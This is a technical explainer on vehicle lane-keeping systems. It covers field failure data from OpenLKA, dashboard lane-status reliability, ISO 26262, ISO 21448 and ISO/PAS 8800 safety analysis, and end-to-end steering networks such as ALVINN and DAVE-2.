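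OpenLKA counts a deviation above 0.25 meters as an anomaly. It counts a deviation above 0.65 meters, or any disengagement (when the system stops steering), as a critical failure. For the 1.8-meter-wide car in a 3.6-meter lane from the earlier examples, a 0.25-meter deviation leaves 65 centimeters to the nearer line, and a 0.65-meter deviation leaves 25. In a three-meter lane, the same car would be five centimeters over the line at 0.65 meters.

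*OpenLKA* sets the lower threshold at the 75th percentile of the deviations in the data, so about a quarter of the readings would exceed it however well the cars drove. An anomaly here is an unusually large offset, which is not necessarily dangerous.

Counting every disengagement as a critical failure is harder to defend, because drivers switch these systems off or override them for many ordinary reasons. Wang and Zhou (2026), two members of the same group, later studied a larger collection of takeovers in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They started with 16,446 clips in which a driver-assistance system disengaged, then removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

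So a disengagement in the log often means that the driver chose to take over. The system may still have been at fault, because a driver who sees the car heading for a truck will take the wheel without waiting for the system to disengage. The log alone doesn't show whether the driver was avoiding a truck or about to pull into a gas station.

### White paint, a merging lane and a sharp bend

Wang and colleagues sort failures by the step that went wrong: perception (finding the lines), planning (turning them into a path) or control (steering along that path). They illustrate each with recordings.

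The perception example comes from a road with white lines on pale pavement. The car drifted 0.4 meters to the right, then swung 0.8 meters to the left, almost to the edge of its lane, while a large truck was passing on that side. The driver took over. *OpenLKA* notes that openpilot's confidence in the lines was also low at that moment because there was so little contrast, so its estimate of 0.8 meters is less certain. But the video shows the truck and the takeover, which make it clear that something went badly wrong.

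Other recordings show the same pattern. In one, a car drifted 0.8 meters where the markings had worn away. In another, a car drifted more than a meter in heavy rain and its lane-keeping system disengaged.

Wang and colleagues compare how two cars handle planning. In a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5's camera detected the lines clearly throughout, but the car moved 0.4 meters to the left as the right-hand side of the lane changed, and the system later disengaged. A controller that follows the lane's midpoint would move the car that far if the right-hand line moved inward by 0.8 meters. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the middle of its lane where another lane split off. The researchers suspect that Ford's software follows the line that hasn't changed, in this case the left one.

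OpenLKA presents this as a guess, and the evidence can do little to confirm or refute it. The two cars drove through different road layouts, and the researchers could not decode the Mach-E's lane detections. The Mach-E may have planned better with the same information, or its camera may have given it better information. The evidence from the Ioniq 5 is stronger, because its log shows that the car went off course even though lane detection was working.

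The example of a control failure involves another Ioniq 5, in a sharp left-hand bend. The system steered left, but the car's sideways acceleration increased too slowly for the tightening road, and the car ended up 1.2 meters right of center. In the 3.6-meter lane used above, its side would have been 30 centimeters over the line. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on steering torque or on how fast the steering angle may change, but do not establish which. The Ioniq 5 accounts for 15% of the hours in the dataset, more than any other model, so its two appearances here are weak evidence that it is worse than other cars.

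These failures need different fixes. The white-on-white failure began in perception, which in recent cars is usually a neural network, so better training images might prevent it. But a CAN log doesn't show what kind of detector a car uses, and Wang and colleagues suspect that many factory systems run older algorithms than openpilot does. The failure in the bend most likely came from numbers that engineers chose, so better training would not have prevented it. Engineers could raise the cap, but a mistaken steering command could then turn the wheel harder. The merge failure probably also came from the hand-written part of the system, since a rule for choosing between two correctly detected lines was missing or wrong.

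### How far cars drift in bends

Wang and colleagues also measured how far cars drift in bends in general. They took the readings from around the tightest part of each bend and fitted a straight line to them:

deviation (in meters) = −8.327κ + 0.214

where κ is the curvature. The line accounts for 67% of the variation in the readings. The minus sign means that cars drift toward the outside of the bend, and the study presents this steady outward drift as one of its three main findings.

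However, the slope is small. In a bend with a radius of 100 meters, or a curvature of 0.01 per meter, it adds only eight centimeters of offset. At a radius of 500 meters it adds less than two. The illustrative controller in the previous section settled 35 centimeters off-center in a bend of that radius when its camera underestimated the curvature by 10%. Production controllers evidently correct steady errors far better than that controller did.

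The constant matters more than the slope on most roads. Even on a straight road, the formula gives an offset of 21 centimeters to one side. At a bend radius of 100 meters, the offset is 13 centimeters when the road bends one way and 30 when it bends the other, and the larger offset would count as an anomaly. The constant may reflect where these cars actually drive. It could also come from a slightly off-center camera or a small bias in openpilot, and the check against sideways speed would miss either error.

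The formula greatly underestimates the worst failures. For the slope alone to produce a 1.2-meter drift, a bend would need a radius of about seven meters, which is close to the tightest turn a car can make. *OpenLKA* mentions deviations of almost 1.5 meters at curvatures above 0.05 per meter, which means radii below 20 meters. At a curvature of 0.05 per meter, the formula gives 0.63 meters even when the constant adds to the drift.

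This is probably because the regression line describes bends that the controller can handle. Once the steering reaches a cap, the car runs wide, as in the earlier example of the 150-meter bend. A highway engineer who used the regression to decide which bends are safe for lane centering would be far too optimistic.

A second formula from Wang and colleagues deals with the cap directly. The steering torque T has to rise with sideways acceleration, v²/R. As a car enters a bend at constant speed, the torque therefore has to increase at the rate

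dT/dt ≈ K·v³·d(1/R)/dx

where K is the torque needed per unit of sideways acceleration and d(1/R)/dx is how quickly the road tightens per meter. Two of the three factors of v come from the acceleration itself. The third is there because a faster car reaches the tighter part of the bend sooner.

If a road goes from straight to a 150-meter radius over 50 meters, a car's sideways acceleration has to rise by 1.1 m/s³ at 72 km/h and by 2.1 m/s³ at 90 km/h. This rate, called lateral jerk, nearly doubles with a 25% increase in speed, and the steering has to keep up. A system that limits how fast its steering torque changes can therefore fail at the entrance to a bend that it could hold once it was in it. The researchers recommend longer transitions into bends and lower posted speeds where the transition is short. Either would help, but rebuilding roads is a slow way to work around a software limit.

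Human drivers in the dataset tended to move slightly toward the inside of a bend, which left more room for a later error. They also moved away from oncoming vehicles, while the lane-keeping systems stayed centered.

### Worn paint, poor contrast and rain

Wang and colleagues rank faded markings, low contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp bends as the most important conditions present when lane keeping failed. Faded markings were worse when combined with poor light, bad weather or a complicated road layout. *OpenLKA* attributes more than 60% of recorded disengagements to visibility problems.

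Estimating the risk of driving on worn markings requires comparing that figure with the share of all driving done in poor visibility. If that share were also 60%, there would be no added risk. Wang and colleagues also recorded ordinary driving, and they trained two programs, each built from many decision trees, to predict normal operation, deviation or disengagement from road and weather conditions. Curvature and lane markings influenced the predictions most, followed by weather and lighting. The risk of deviation rose noticeably above a curvature of 0.006 per meter (a radius of 167 meters), and reliability fell above 60.7 mph (98 km/h).

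The data aren't precise enough to justify the decimal in 60.7. Still, the two thresholds are roughly consistent with the limit on sideways acceleration. With a maximum of 3 m/s², a car can hold a bend with a 167-meter radius only up to about 81 km/h.

Evidence on perception alone comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, who analyzed 39,800 seconds from the more difficult part of the dataset. They counted how often openpilot's confidence in the lane lines fell below 0.5:

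| Markings | Share of seconds with low openpilot confidence |
|---|---|
| Clear | 8% |
| Faded | 13% |
| Low contrast | 18% |
| Hidden, for example by vehicles | 24% |

The order makes sense, but some of the difference comes from the roads where bad markings occur. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for speed, curvature, light and traffic, the odds of low confidence were 1.31 times as high on faded or low-contrast markings as on clear ones, and 1.18 times as high on wet surfaces as on dry ones. Neither result was statistically significant. Rain does sometimes make some systems fail, as the recording of the one-meter drift shows, but these data are too limited to estimate how often.

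Speed had a much stronger effect, in the opposite direction from that in the failure study. The odds of low confidence were 85% lower when cars drove about 30 km/h faster, presumably because fast roads tend to have better paint and gentler bends. When lane keeping becomes less reliable above 60 mph, the cause is therefore more likely to be insufficient steering than poorly visible lines.

Road agencies have reached similar conclusions with other instruments. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Thousand-mile trek collects data on Minnesota’s readiness for automated vehicles* (2023) describes a four-day, 1,086-mile drive around the state. Trouble spots included worn lines, poor contrast, tight bends, ramps and construction work. A study from Indiana, *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* (2021), used a car's lane-keeping signals over more than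 5,000 miles of interstate to help decide which markings to repaint first, a method that works only if the signal gets worse as the paint wears.

### The lane status on the dashboard

Drivers depend on the same signal, which many cars show as lane lines on the dashboard that change color or disappear when the camera loses the markings. A driver has no other direct way to know whether the system can still detect the lane. Yang and colleagues ran their study mainly to find out how far drivers can trust this display.

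Their sample covers 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models. They used the CAN log to work out whether the status in each second was "detected" or "not detected". They also needed to know whether the markings really were hard to see, but there was no record of that.

They solved this with a latent-class model, a method from medical testing. Doctors sometimes have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. If the tests make mistakes independently, agreement beyond chance must come from the disease itself. Doctors can then use the pattern of agreement and disagreement to estimate how common the disease is and how often each test is right.

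Here the "disease" is a second in which the markings are hard to see. The three tests are the dashboard status, whether openpilot's confidence is below 0.5, and whether the driver turns the wheel unusually hard within the next three seconds. Each test gives a yes or no, so there are eight possible combinations. Fitting the model means finding the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurred.

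For example, the model gives the share of seconds in which the status was "detected" while openpilot's confidence was low as

0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.062

The first product covers the 13% of seconds with degraded markings. The status misses 53% of these, and openpilot catches 80%. The second covers the other 87%, where the status is correctly "detected" 84% of the time and openpilot wrongly signals uncertainty 1% of the time. The actual share was 0.060.

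The dashboard status therefore caught only 47% of the degraded seconds, against 80% for openpilot. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 34–62% and 59–100%. A direct count gives nearly the same result, since the status was "not detected" in 45% of the seconds when openpilot's confidence was low. Yang and colleagues also found that in half of the low-confidence episodes lasting two seconds or more, the status never changed to "not detected". When it did change, it usually did so at once, so reports were more often missing than late.

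The makes differed a great deal:

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds of driving | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| "Not detected" on clear markings | 31% | 14% | 5% |
| "Not detected" on faded markings | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Degraded seconds reported | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Low-confidence episodes never reported | 50% | 54% | 10% |

Honda's figures come from a single model driven on its own set of roads, so they are a poor basis for choosing a car, but they suggest that more complete reporting is possible. Part of the gap may come from how each maker decides when to change the display, rather than from what its camera can see.

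Oddly, Toyota's status was "not detected" less of the time on faded markings than on clear ones. Yang and colleagues looked separately at how often the status was lost and how quickly it came back. On faded markings, it was lost about as often as on clear ones but seemed to come back sooner, although the difference in recovery was not statistically significant. A road agency that ranked roads by this signal could repaint the wrong ones.

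Yang and colleagues then examined the "silent" seconds, when the status stayed at "detected" although openpilot's confidence was low. There were 216 of these per hour of driving. In 78% of them the driver was already steering, mostly through sharp turns at low speed. In the other 22%, or 48 seconds per hour, the driver applied little torque, leaving the steering largely to the system.

In that second group, the car's position varied much more over the following three seconds, with a median standard deviation of 12.2 centimeters, compared with 4.2 when the status was "detected" and openpilot's confidence was also high. Adjusted for speed, bends and car model, the variation was about 60% larger. The car moved sideways by more than half a meter in 46% of the cases in the second group and in 6% of the others.

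This is the most worrying result in the study, but it rests on only 500 seconds of driving and on position measurements from openpilot. The researchers selected these seconds because openpilot's confidence was low, which is also when its readings are noisier, so some of the extra movement may be measurement noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best. That only partly resolves the problem, because openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too.

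The latent-class estimate has a similar weakness. It assumes that the three signals make independent errors, although two of them come from cameras that look at the same road. Three signals aren't enough to test this assumption, because the model has seven unknowns and only seven independent numbers to fit. When the researchers tried several strengths of correlation between the two cameras' errors, the estimated share of degraded seconds that the status caught fell to between 39% and 45%. Assuming independence therefore makes the main estimate, if anything, too favorable to the carmakers.

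OpenLKA did not vary the link between openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering, which seems at least as important. Drivers steer hard in sharp turns, where openpilot's confidence also often drops, so some of the seconds that the model classifies as "degraded" may simply be turns. The direct count of 45% avoids this problem because it doesn't use the driver's steering, but it depends entirely on openpilot's confidence. If a factory camera detected the lane well while openpilot had low confidence, the camera would still be counted as having failed to report a problem.

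Yang and colleagues propose two ways to settle the matter. People could label a sample of scenes by hand to show whether the lines were visible. Precise satellite positioning, matched to a lane-level map, could measure the car's path without a camera.

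## The US safety analysis of a generic lane-centering system

The failures in *OpenLKA* happened on the road, in cars already on sale. Carmakers also look for possible failures before a car is built. For malfunctions in electronics and software, they follow a voluntary standard, ISO 26262, but they rarely publish the results. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) is a public example, written for NHTSA at the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research center.

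The study analyzes a generic system with five kinds of parts: sensors that find the lane, a control module that computes the steering, the driver's switches, sensors that check the driver's attention, and the connections between them. Separate reports cover the steering and brakes. The study follows the concept phase of ISO 26262, in which engineers work out, before choosing any hardware, what a system must never do. NHTSA published it as research, so its requirements are examples that carmakers don't have to follow.

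The analysts listed 24 functions of the system, such as detecting the left-hand marking, and applied seven guide words to each, including "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For the calculation of steering torque, "incorrect direction" means that the module steers left when the car needs to go right. With this method, called a hazard and operability study, the analysts found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They used it and a second method, described below, to identify five hazards: the system can steer too little, steer too much, switch off without warning, hand over control badly, or interfere with another system such as stability control.

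### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales:

| Scale | What it measures | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | How badly a crash would hurt people | S3: fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones with survival uncertain |
| Exposure (E0 to E4) | How often the car is in the driving situation | E4: for example, more than 10% of operating time |
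| Controllability (C0 to C3) | How easily the driver or others can avoid the harm | C3: difficult or impossible |

Exposure refers to the situation, such as driving on a highway at 110 km/h, not to how often the fault occurs. An annex to the standard gives rough figures for controllability. At least 99% of drivers can handle a C1 situation, at least 90% can handle C2, and fewer than 90% can handle C3.

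A lookup table turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. QM, for "quality management", is below A and means that a carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough. In the table, class numbers that add up to 10 give D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C1 therefore gets B, and the same hazard with C3 gets D.

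A higher level requires stricter development methods, more thorough fault detection and rarer hardware failures. For ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation.

Becker and colleagues rated every hazard in 48 driving situations, which differ in speed, road type, presence of pedestrians and whether the driver is maneuvering. A hazard's overall rating is its worst one, which doesn't always come from the fastest driving. In NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018), too much steering is rated D on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h but only C above 130 km/h, because cars spend less time at that speed.

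### The same hazard with and without an attentive driver

If the system steers too little on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h and the car heads for a solid object beside the road, the severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. Becker and colleagues rate controllability C1 if the driver is watching the road, which gives ASIL B, and C3 if the driver is not, which gives ASIL D.

Four of the five hazards show the same jump:

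| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | D |
| Too much steering | D | D |
| Switching off without warning | B | D |
| Poor handover between driver and system | B | D |
| Interference with another system | B | D |

The last column should be empty for a Level 2 system, because the driver is by definition always ready to take over. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) includes it because distracted drivers need time to respond. In one study, they took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning sound or vibration. Other research suggests that drivers can take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

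The difference matters most in a bend. If the steering straightens at the start of a bend with a 500-meter radius, a car at 100 km/h is 38 centimeters off-center after 0.7 seconds. In the 3.6-meter lane used earlier, that leaves the driver about half a meter to recover. The car crosses the line after 1.1 seconds, so a driver who needs 10 seconds will be far off the road.

Brewer and colleagues suggest treating inattention as foreseeable misuse, which engineers have to plan for even though the manual forbids it. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, and later crashes involving inattentive drivers support it. But the attentive column applies to systems "designed to ensure" that the driver stays engaged, and the study gives no test for meeting that condition. A carmaker can therefore decide for itself that its driver monitoring is good enough and develop most of the system to ASIL B. If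 the monitoring works poorly, that rating is wrong for all four of those hazards.

The choice also affects the hardware. A system that detects a fault can switch off if the driver is attentive. Otherwise, it has to keep steering until the driver is ready to take over, which may require a second controller, a second power supply and a backup for the steering motor. Becker and colleagues suggest that the most fault-tolerant design should be able to continue for minutes rather than seconds.

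### From unintended steering to a torque limit

Too much steering is rated D even with an attentive driver. The rating assumes no limit on the system's torque, so in the worst case the motor could turn the wheel harder than the driver can resist. Even a moderate error that accelerates a centered car sideways at 3 m/s² would bring it to the line in about 0.8 seconds.

The rating leads to a safety goal, which states what the system must achieve without saying how. Here the goal is to prevent excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane, to the standard of ASIL D. The analysts then looked for causes within each component. In the control module they found, among others, a hardware fault and an error in the torque calculation. From these they derived technical requirements, including the following:

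- Detect electronic failures in the control module.
- Limit the system's torque to what the current use requires.
- Check that each calculated torque is valid and correct.
- If the calculated torque exceeds the limit, switch to a safe state and notify the driver.

An engineer can test this chain by causing the fault on purpose. In one proposed test, the car follows the correct path at 40 to 100 km/h while testers inject a false torque command or swap the signals for the left and right markings. The car passes if it stays in its lane or reaches a safe state.

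The study does not set the important numbers. Its limit on sideways acceleration, for example, is "TBD m/s²" (to be determined). That is reasonable for a generic system, but choosing the number is difficult because a limit that prevents too much steering can cause too little. Becker and colleagues mention 3 newton-meters as a possible torque limit and note that it may restrict the bends a system can handle. The Ioniq 5 that ran wide in the previous section probably reached such a limit. ISO 26262 does not settle the trade-off, although the ratings favor a low limit when the driver is attentive, because too much steering is rated D and too little only B.

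### Two searches for causes

The analysts used two methods to find what could cause the hazards. In a failure mode effects analysis (FMEA), they worked from the bottom up, listing the ways each part could fail and tracing each failure to its effect on the car. They found 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults. The control module accounts for 16 of the failure modes and the lane-detection sensors for six. A failed torque calculation, for instance, could result from a broken circuit, a short in a connector, crashed firmware or an error in the algorithm.

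Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a top-down method that treats the car as a set of controllers that issue commands, and identifies circumstances in which a command, or the lack of one, is unsafe. The analysts examined six commands, three from the control module and three from the driver. They found 48 ways in which giving or omitting these commands could be unsafe, and 1,005 factors that could cause them.

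STPA can find hazards that arise from interactions between systems, even when each system works as its designers intended. In one of the study's examples, stability control brakes the wheels on one side, which also turns the car. The lane-centering module does not account for this and steers too much.

Another example is the rule that a Level 1 or Level 2 system should disengage when the driver stops paying attention. STPA lists this as an unsafe command because for a moment neither the system nor the driver may be steering. According to its owner's manual, one system could switch off as little as five seconds after the first sign of inattention. The rule encourages drivers to stay alert, but it withdraws steering from those least ready to take over. An FMEA that lists broken parts would not identify this problem, because it can occur when every part is working.

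The totals are a poor guide to risk. Almost 60% of the 1,005 causal factors are disturbances from outside the system or from neighboring parts of the car, such as electromagnetic interference, vibration, heat and moisture. The analysts applied much the same list of disturbances to many components and connections, so the count grows with the number of parts. They didn't estimate how likely any cause was, because a generic system has no failure data.

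### A tar seam is not a fault

Suppose a wet tar seam runs one meter inside the right-hand line, and the perception network misidentifies the seam as the line. The midpoint of the apparent lane is then half a meter too far left, and the car moves there. This can happen without any of the 211 faults occurring. The camera has power, its messages arrive intact, the network does its arithmetic correctly, and the controller requests a torque well within its limit.

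The effect does belong to one of the five hazards if the car leaves its lane, but Becker and colleagues exclude this kind of cause. They leave out perception failures that don't come from malfunctioning electronics, and say that such failures need a separate analysis. The current version of the standard's concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), also does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken.

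The usual defenses against faults do little when the system mistakes a tar seam for a painted line. According to Becker and colleagues, a basic sensor check catches readings that are out of range or stuck. Better checks also catch constant offsets and oscillations. But a tar seam's position changes as smoothly as a painted line's, so the reading looks normal unless it conflicts with an independent source.

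Redundant sensors can give a false sense of safety. A system with three identical cameras can detect when one breaks by comparing it with the other two, but if all three run the same network, they will probably all misread the seam in the same way. A lidar might distinguish the seam from a lane line because tar and paint reflect laser light differently. Yet the study rates identical backups as generally suitable for all levels of automation, and a mix of sensor types as needing further analysis at Levels 4 and 5. That makes sense for broken parts, since identical sensors are easier to compare, but a mix should be preferred for misread roads.

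Becker and colleagues do mention the problem. In addition to 47 functional safety requirements, they list 26 that fall outside the concept phase of ISO 26262. One is to detect perception failures caused by weather, lighting, or misleading features such as "ghost markings", skid marks and debris. They don't explain how a system could do this, and none of their seven example test scenarios includes a misleading road.

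The field data were too sparse to show how much the gap mattered. NHTSA found no recalls directly attributable to lane keeping or lane centering for model years 2002 to 2015, and only 12 relevant complaints from owners. The most common complaint was that the system was unavailable or did not intervene. Where a complaint gave a cause, it was usually a software error, but an owner can hardly tell a software error from a detector reaching its limits on a bad road.

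### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. Under the standard, the network's tendency to confuse tar with paint is a functional insufficiency. The wet seam, perhaps together with a low sun and a worn line, is the triggering condition that turns the insufficiency into a wrong steering command. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

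An engineer who applied it to the tar seam would start with the hazard, a car that steers out of its lane, and decide how rare it has to be. The engineer would then list road features that could fool the detector, such as seams, skid marks, guardrail shadows and old construction lines, and change the system to handle them. More images of wet seams might improve the network, and a rule could reject a line that suddenly jumps inward. If neither is enough, the maker can restrict the operating domain, for example by switching lane centering off in heavy rain. Tests on roads with seams show whether the changes worked.

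ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testing a known hazard is fairly efficient, because engineers can drive over the same wet road seam repeatedly. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are much harder to test, because developers can only look for them by driving widely, simulating many variations and monitoring cars already sold.

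This is slow, because a developer who wants 95% confidence that dangerous misreadings occur less than once per 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours of driving without one. If they occurred at random once per 10,000 hours, there would be about a 5% chance of driving that long without one. A perfect record over the 389 hours of *OpenLKA* would have shown, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below one per 130 hours. If the developer then retrains the network, the old hours no longer count in full, because the new version may fail in different places.

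### Training data and performance in ISO/PAS 8800

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 was written mainly for components that learn from examples. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) fills part of this gap and deals mainly with machine learning. It covers systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, as in ISO 26262, and also what ISO calls "output insufficiencies", such as a tar seam reported as a lane line.

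The document has a chapter on data and a section on metrics and thresholds. For a network, many requirements have to be written for the training examples instead of the code. A data requirement for a lane detector might specify a minimum number of wet roads with tar seams, recorded in several regions and at several times of day. It could also limit labeling errors and forbid using images from the same drive for both training and testing, since the network could then score well by recognizing a road it has already seen.

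The choice of metric matters as much as the data. The F1 scores described earlier measure how many lines a detector finds, but they don't separate a harmless error, such as one missed line far ahead, from a dangerous one, such as a line misplaced by a meter close to the car. How long an error lasts also matters, because the Kalman filter absorbs most of an error in a single image but not one that lasts for ten. A useful threshold would therefore limit how often large errors persist for several images. It would apply separately to rain, darkness and worn paint, because a good average can hide a poor result in any one of these conditions.

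ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties that can support a safety argument, but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Developers have to choose the metrics, justify the thresholds and show that the data are representative, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions.

The three documents are at different stages:

| Document | Subject | Current edition | Status |
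|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 | Published; Part 3 is due for revision |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | First edition, 2022 | Published as a full standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | First edition, December 2024 | Published; due for revision |

Becker and colleagues used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among experts. ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

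### Can a learned component be assured?

Some engineers hold that such work can never assure the safety of a neural network, because a network has no line-by-line specification. ISO 26262 expects developers to trace software back to requirements, so that a reviewer can compare what the code does with what it should do. A network's individual weights don't correspond to requirements. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies and adds correctly, but that would also be true if the weights were random.

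This is true, but hand-written perception has much the same problem. Anyone can read the rules in Aly's lane detector, but they aren't enough to predict which crosswalks the program will mistake for lane lines. Aly found out by running it on recorded street scenes. The difficulty with either method is that no one can define a lane line exactly in terms of pixels. ISO 26262 also doesn't require proof that ordinary software is free of errors. For software, ASIL D means strict development and testing methods, not a measured failure rate.

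The objection is stronger for an end-to-end policy. People can agree roughly where a lane line runs and measure the network's error against it, but there is no single correct path around a parked van, so it is less clear what the tests should measure.

Rare, unknown inputs are the more serious problem. Data requirements help only with conditions that somebody thought to include, and testing can't cover the rest if the target failure rate is very low. To show by driving alone that dangerous misreadings are as rare as hardware failures under ASIL D, a developer would need about 300 million hours without one. Hardware engineers avoid this by adding up the known failure rates of individual parts, but no such rates exist for a network's misreadings. ISO 21448 lets developers justify their own target instead of requiring the hardware figure. This makes the task feasible, but leaves room for dispute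 over what the target should be.

A runtime monitor can catch some errors that testing missed. It checks the network's output while the car is driving, for instance against a map or the expected lane width. In the tar seam example, the lane would appear to shrink from 3.6 to 2.6 meters, and a monitor applying Toyota's three-meter minimum for lane centering would reject it. The same check would miss a seam only half a meter inside the line. Monitors that rely on the camera's own confidence seem weaker. One no better than the dashboard status that Yang and colleagues studied would miss about half of the errors, though that status is a display and not a purpose-built monitor.

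Bounded outputs offer a firmer guarantee. Separate, hand-written code can cap the steering command whatever the network outputs, as openpilot's does. Engineers can specify this code line by line and develop it to ASIL D. The cap works for inputs that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't depend on the image. But it limits only how hard the car steers, so the car can still steer gently toward a tar seam.

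The claim that learned components cannot be assured is therefore too broad. For a network that has to keep the car in its lane on its own, the available tests provide far weaker evidence than engineers can give for hardware. A Level 2 network needs less evidence because a driver can correct a gentle error in time. This holds only if the driver is watching, the same assumption that separates ASIL B from ASIL D in the NHTSA study.

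## Networks trained to steer: ALVINN, DAVE-2 and openpilot

Engineers shape the steering of an end-to-end policy through the examples they train it on, since it has no gains to tune or line-following rule to correct. The approach is older than any lane-keeping system on sale. In 1989, a small neural network steered a van along a path through the woods at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

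### ALVINN and its artificial roads

The network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), took as input a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes 45 output units for steering, each for one curvature between a sharp left and a sharp right. The van followed the curvature whose unit had the highest value.

Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images because collecting enough real ones would have been difficult. For each image, the correct answer was the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven meters ahead. On new artificial images, the network came within two units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. It then steered the van along a 400-meter path at half a meter per second, in sunny fall weather.

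A hand-written program from another group at the university drove the same course about as accurately as the network and twice as fast, though on a more powerful computer. Training the network took half an hour, while the hand-written systems had taken many months of programming and tuning. The half hour does not include writing the program that drew the roads.

When the road forked, ALVINN could output two very different directions at once, and the steering would then swing back and forth between them.

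*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version of ALVINN that trained on camera images and a person's steering while that person drove the van at about 4 mph for five minutes. The network could then drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road it had not trained on. Pomerleau had not programmed it to detect painted lines or road edges, but its intermediate units came to respond to the lines on a two-lane highway and to the edges on single-lane roads.

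### DAVE-2 and its autonomy score

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA that steered a car on public roads. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 weights. It took the image from one camera and output the curvature of the car's path as a single number, negative for left turns. It used curvature instead of turning radius because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, where the curvature is zero.

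The researchers recorded about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey, in conditions that included fog, snow and glare from a low sun. They read the driver's steering from the CAN bus and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. They gave bends a larger share of the examples so that the network would not learn to favor driving straight. Training reduced the average squared difference between the network's curvature and the driver's.

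A network with a single output cannot swing between two directions as ALVINN did, but training it to minimize squared error can teach it to steer toward the divider at a fork. If half the drivers in the examples went left and half went right, the output with the lowest average squared error is straight ahead.

Before the road tests, Bojarski and colleagues ran their networks in a simulator built from recorded video of about 100 miles of driving. The simulator shifted each frame to show roughly what the camera would have recorded from the simulated car's position. Whenever the car was more than one meter from the lane center, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The score was

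autonomy = (1 − 6n/t) × 100%

where n is the number of interventions and t is the length of the test in seconds. The 6 is the number of seconds that the researchers assumed a driver would need to take over, recenter the car and switch the system back on. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%.

In road tests of DAVE-2, NVIDIA measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. The share was about 98% on a typical drive from the company's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without an intervention.

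If each takeover lasted six seconds, a score of 98% means the driver had to take over about once every five minutes. The simulator's one-meter limit was also lenient, since a 1.8-meter-wide car that is one meter off center in a 3.6-meter lane is already 10 centimeters over the line. And a score based on time counts a drift toward an empty shoulder the same as a drift toward a truck.

### Why small steering errors compound

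DAVE-2 and later versions of ALVINN used imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce a human driver's steering. This works well as long as new images resemble the training images. But the network's steering affects the next image. If it steers slightly too far right, the next image is taken from farther right than a person would have driven. The training data contains few such images, so the next error is likely to be larger.

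Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds for this effect. Suppose a drive consists of T steering decisions, and the network makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that a human driver gets into. The expected number of mistakes over the whole drive can then be as high as

εT²

At each of the T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most ε. In the worst case, that mistake puts the car somewhere so unfamiliar that all the remaining steps, up to T of them, also go wrong.

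If the network instead trains on the situations that its own driving leads to, and its error rate there is ε, the bound is

εT

With five decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 300 decisions. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is 90 mistakes and the second is 0.3. For a two-minute drive, the bounds are 360 and 0.6.

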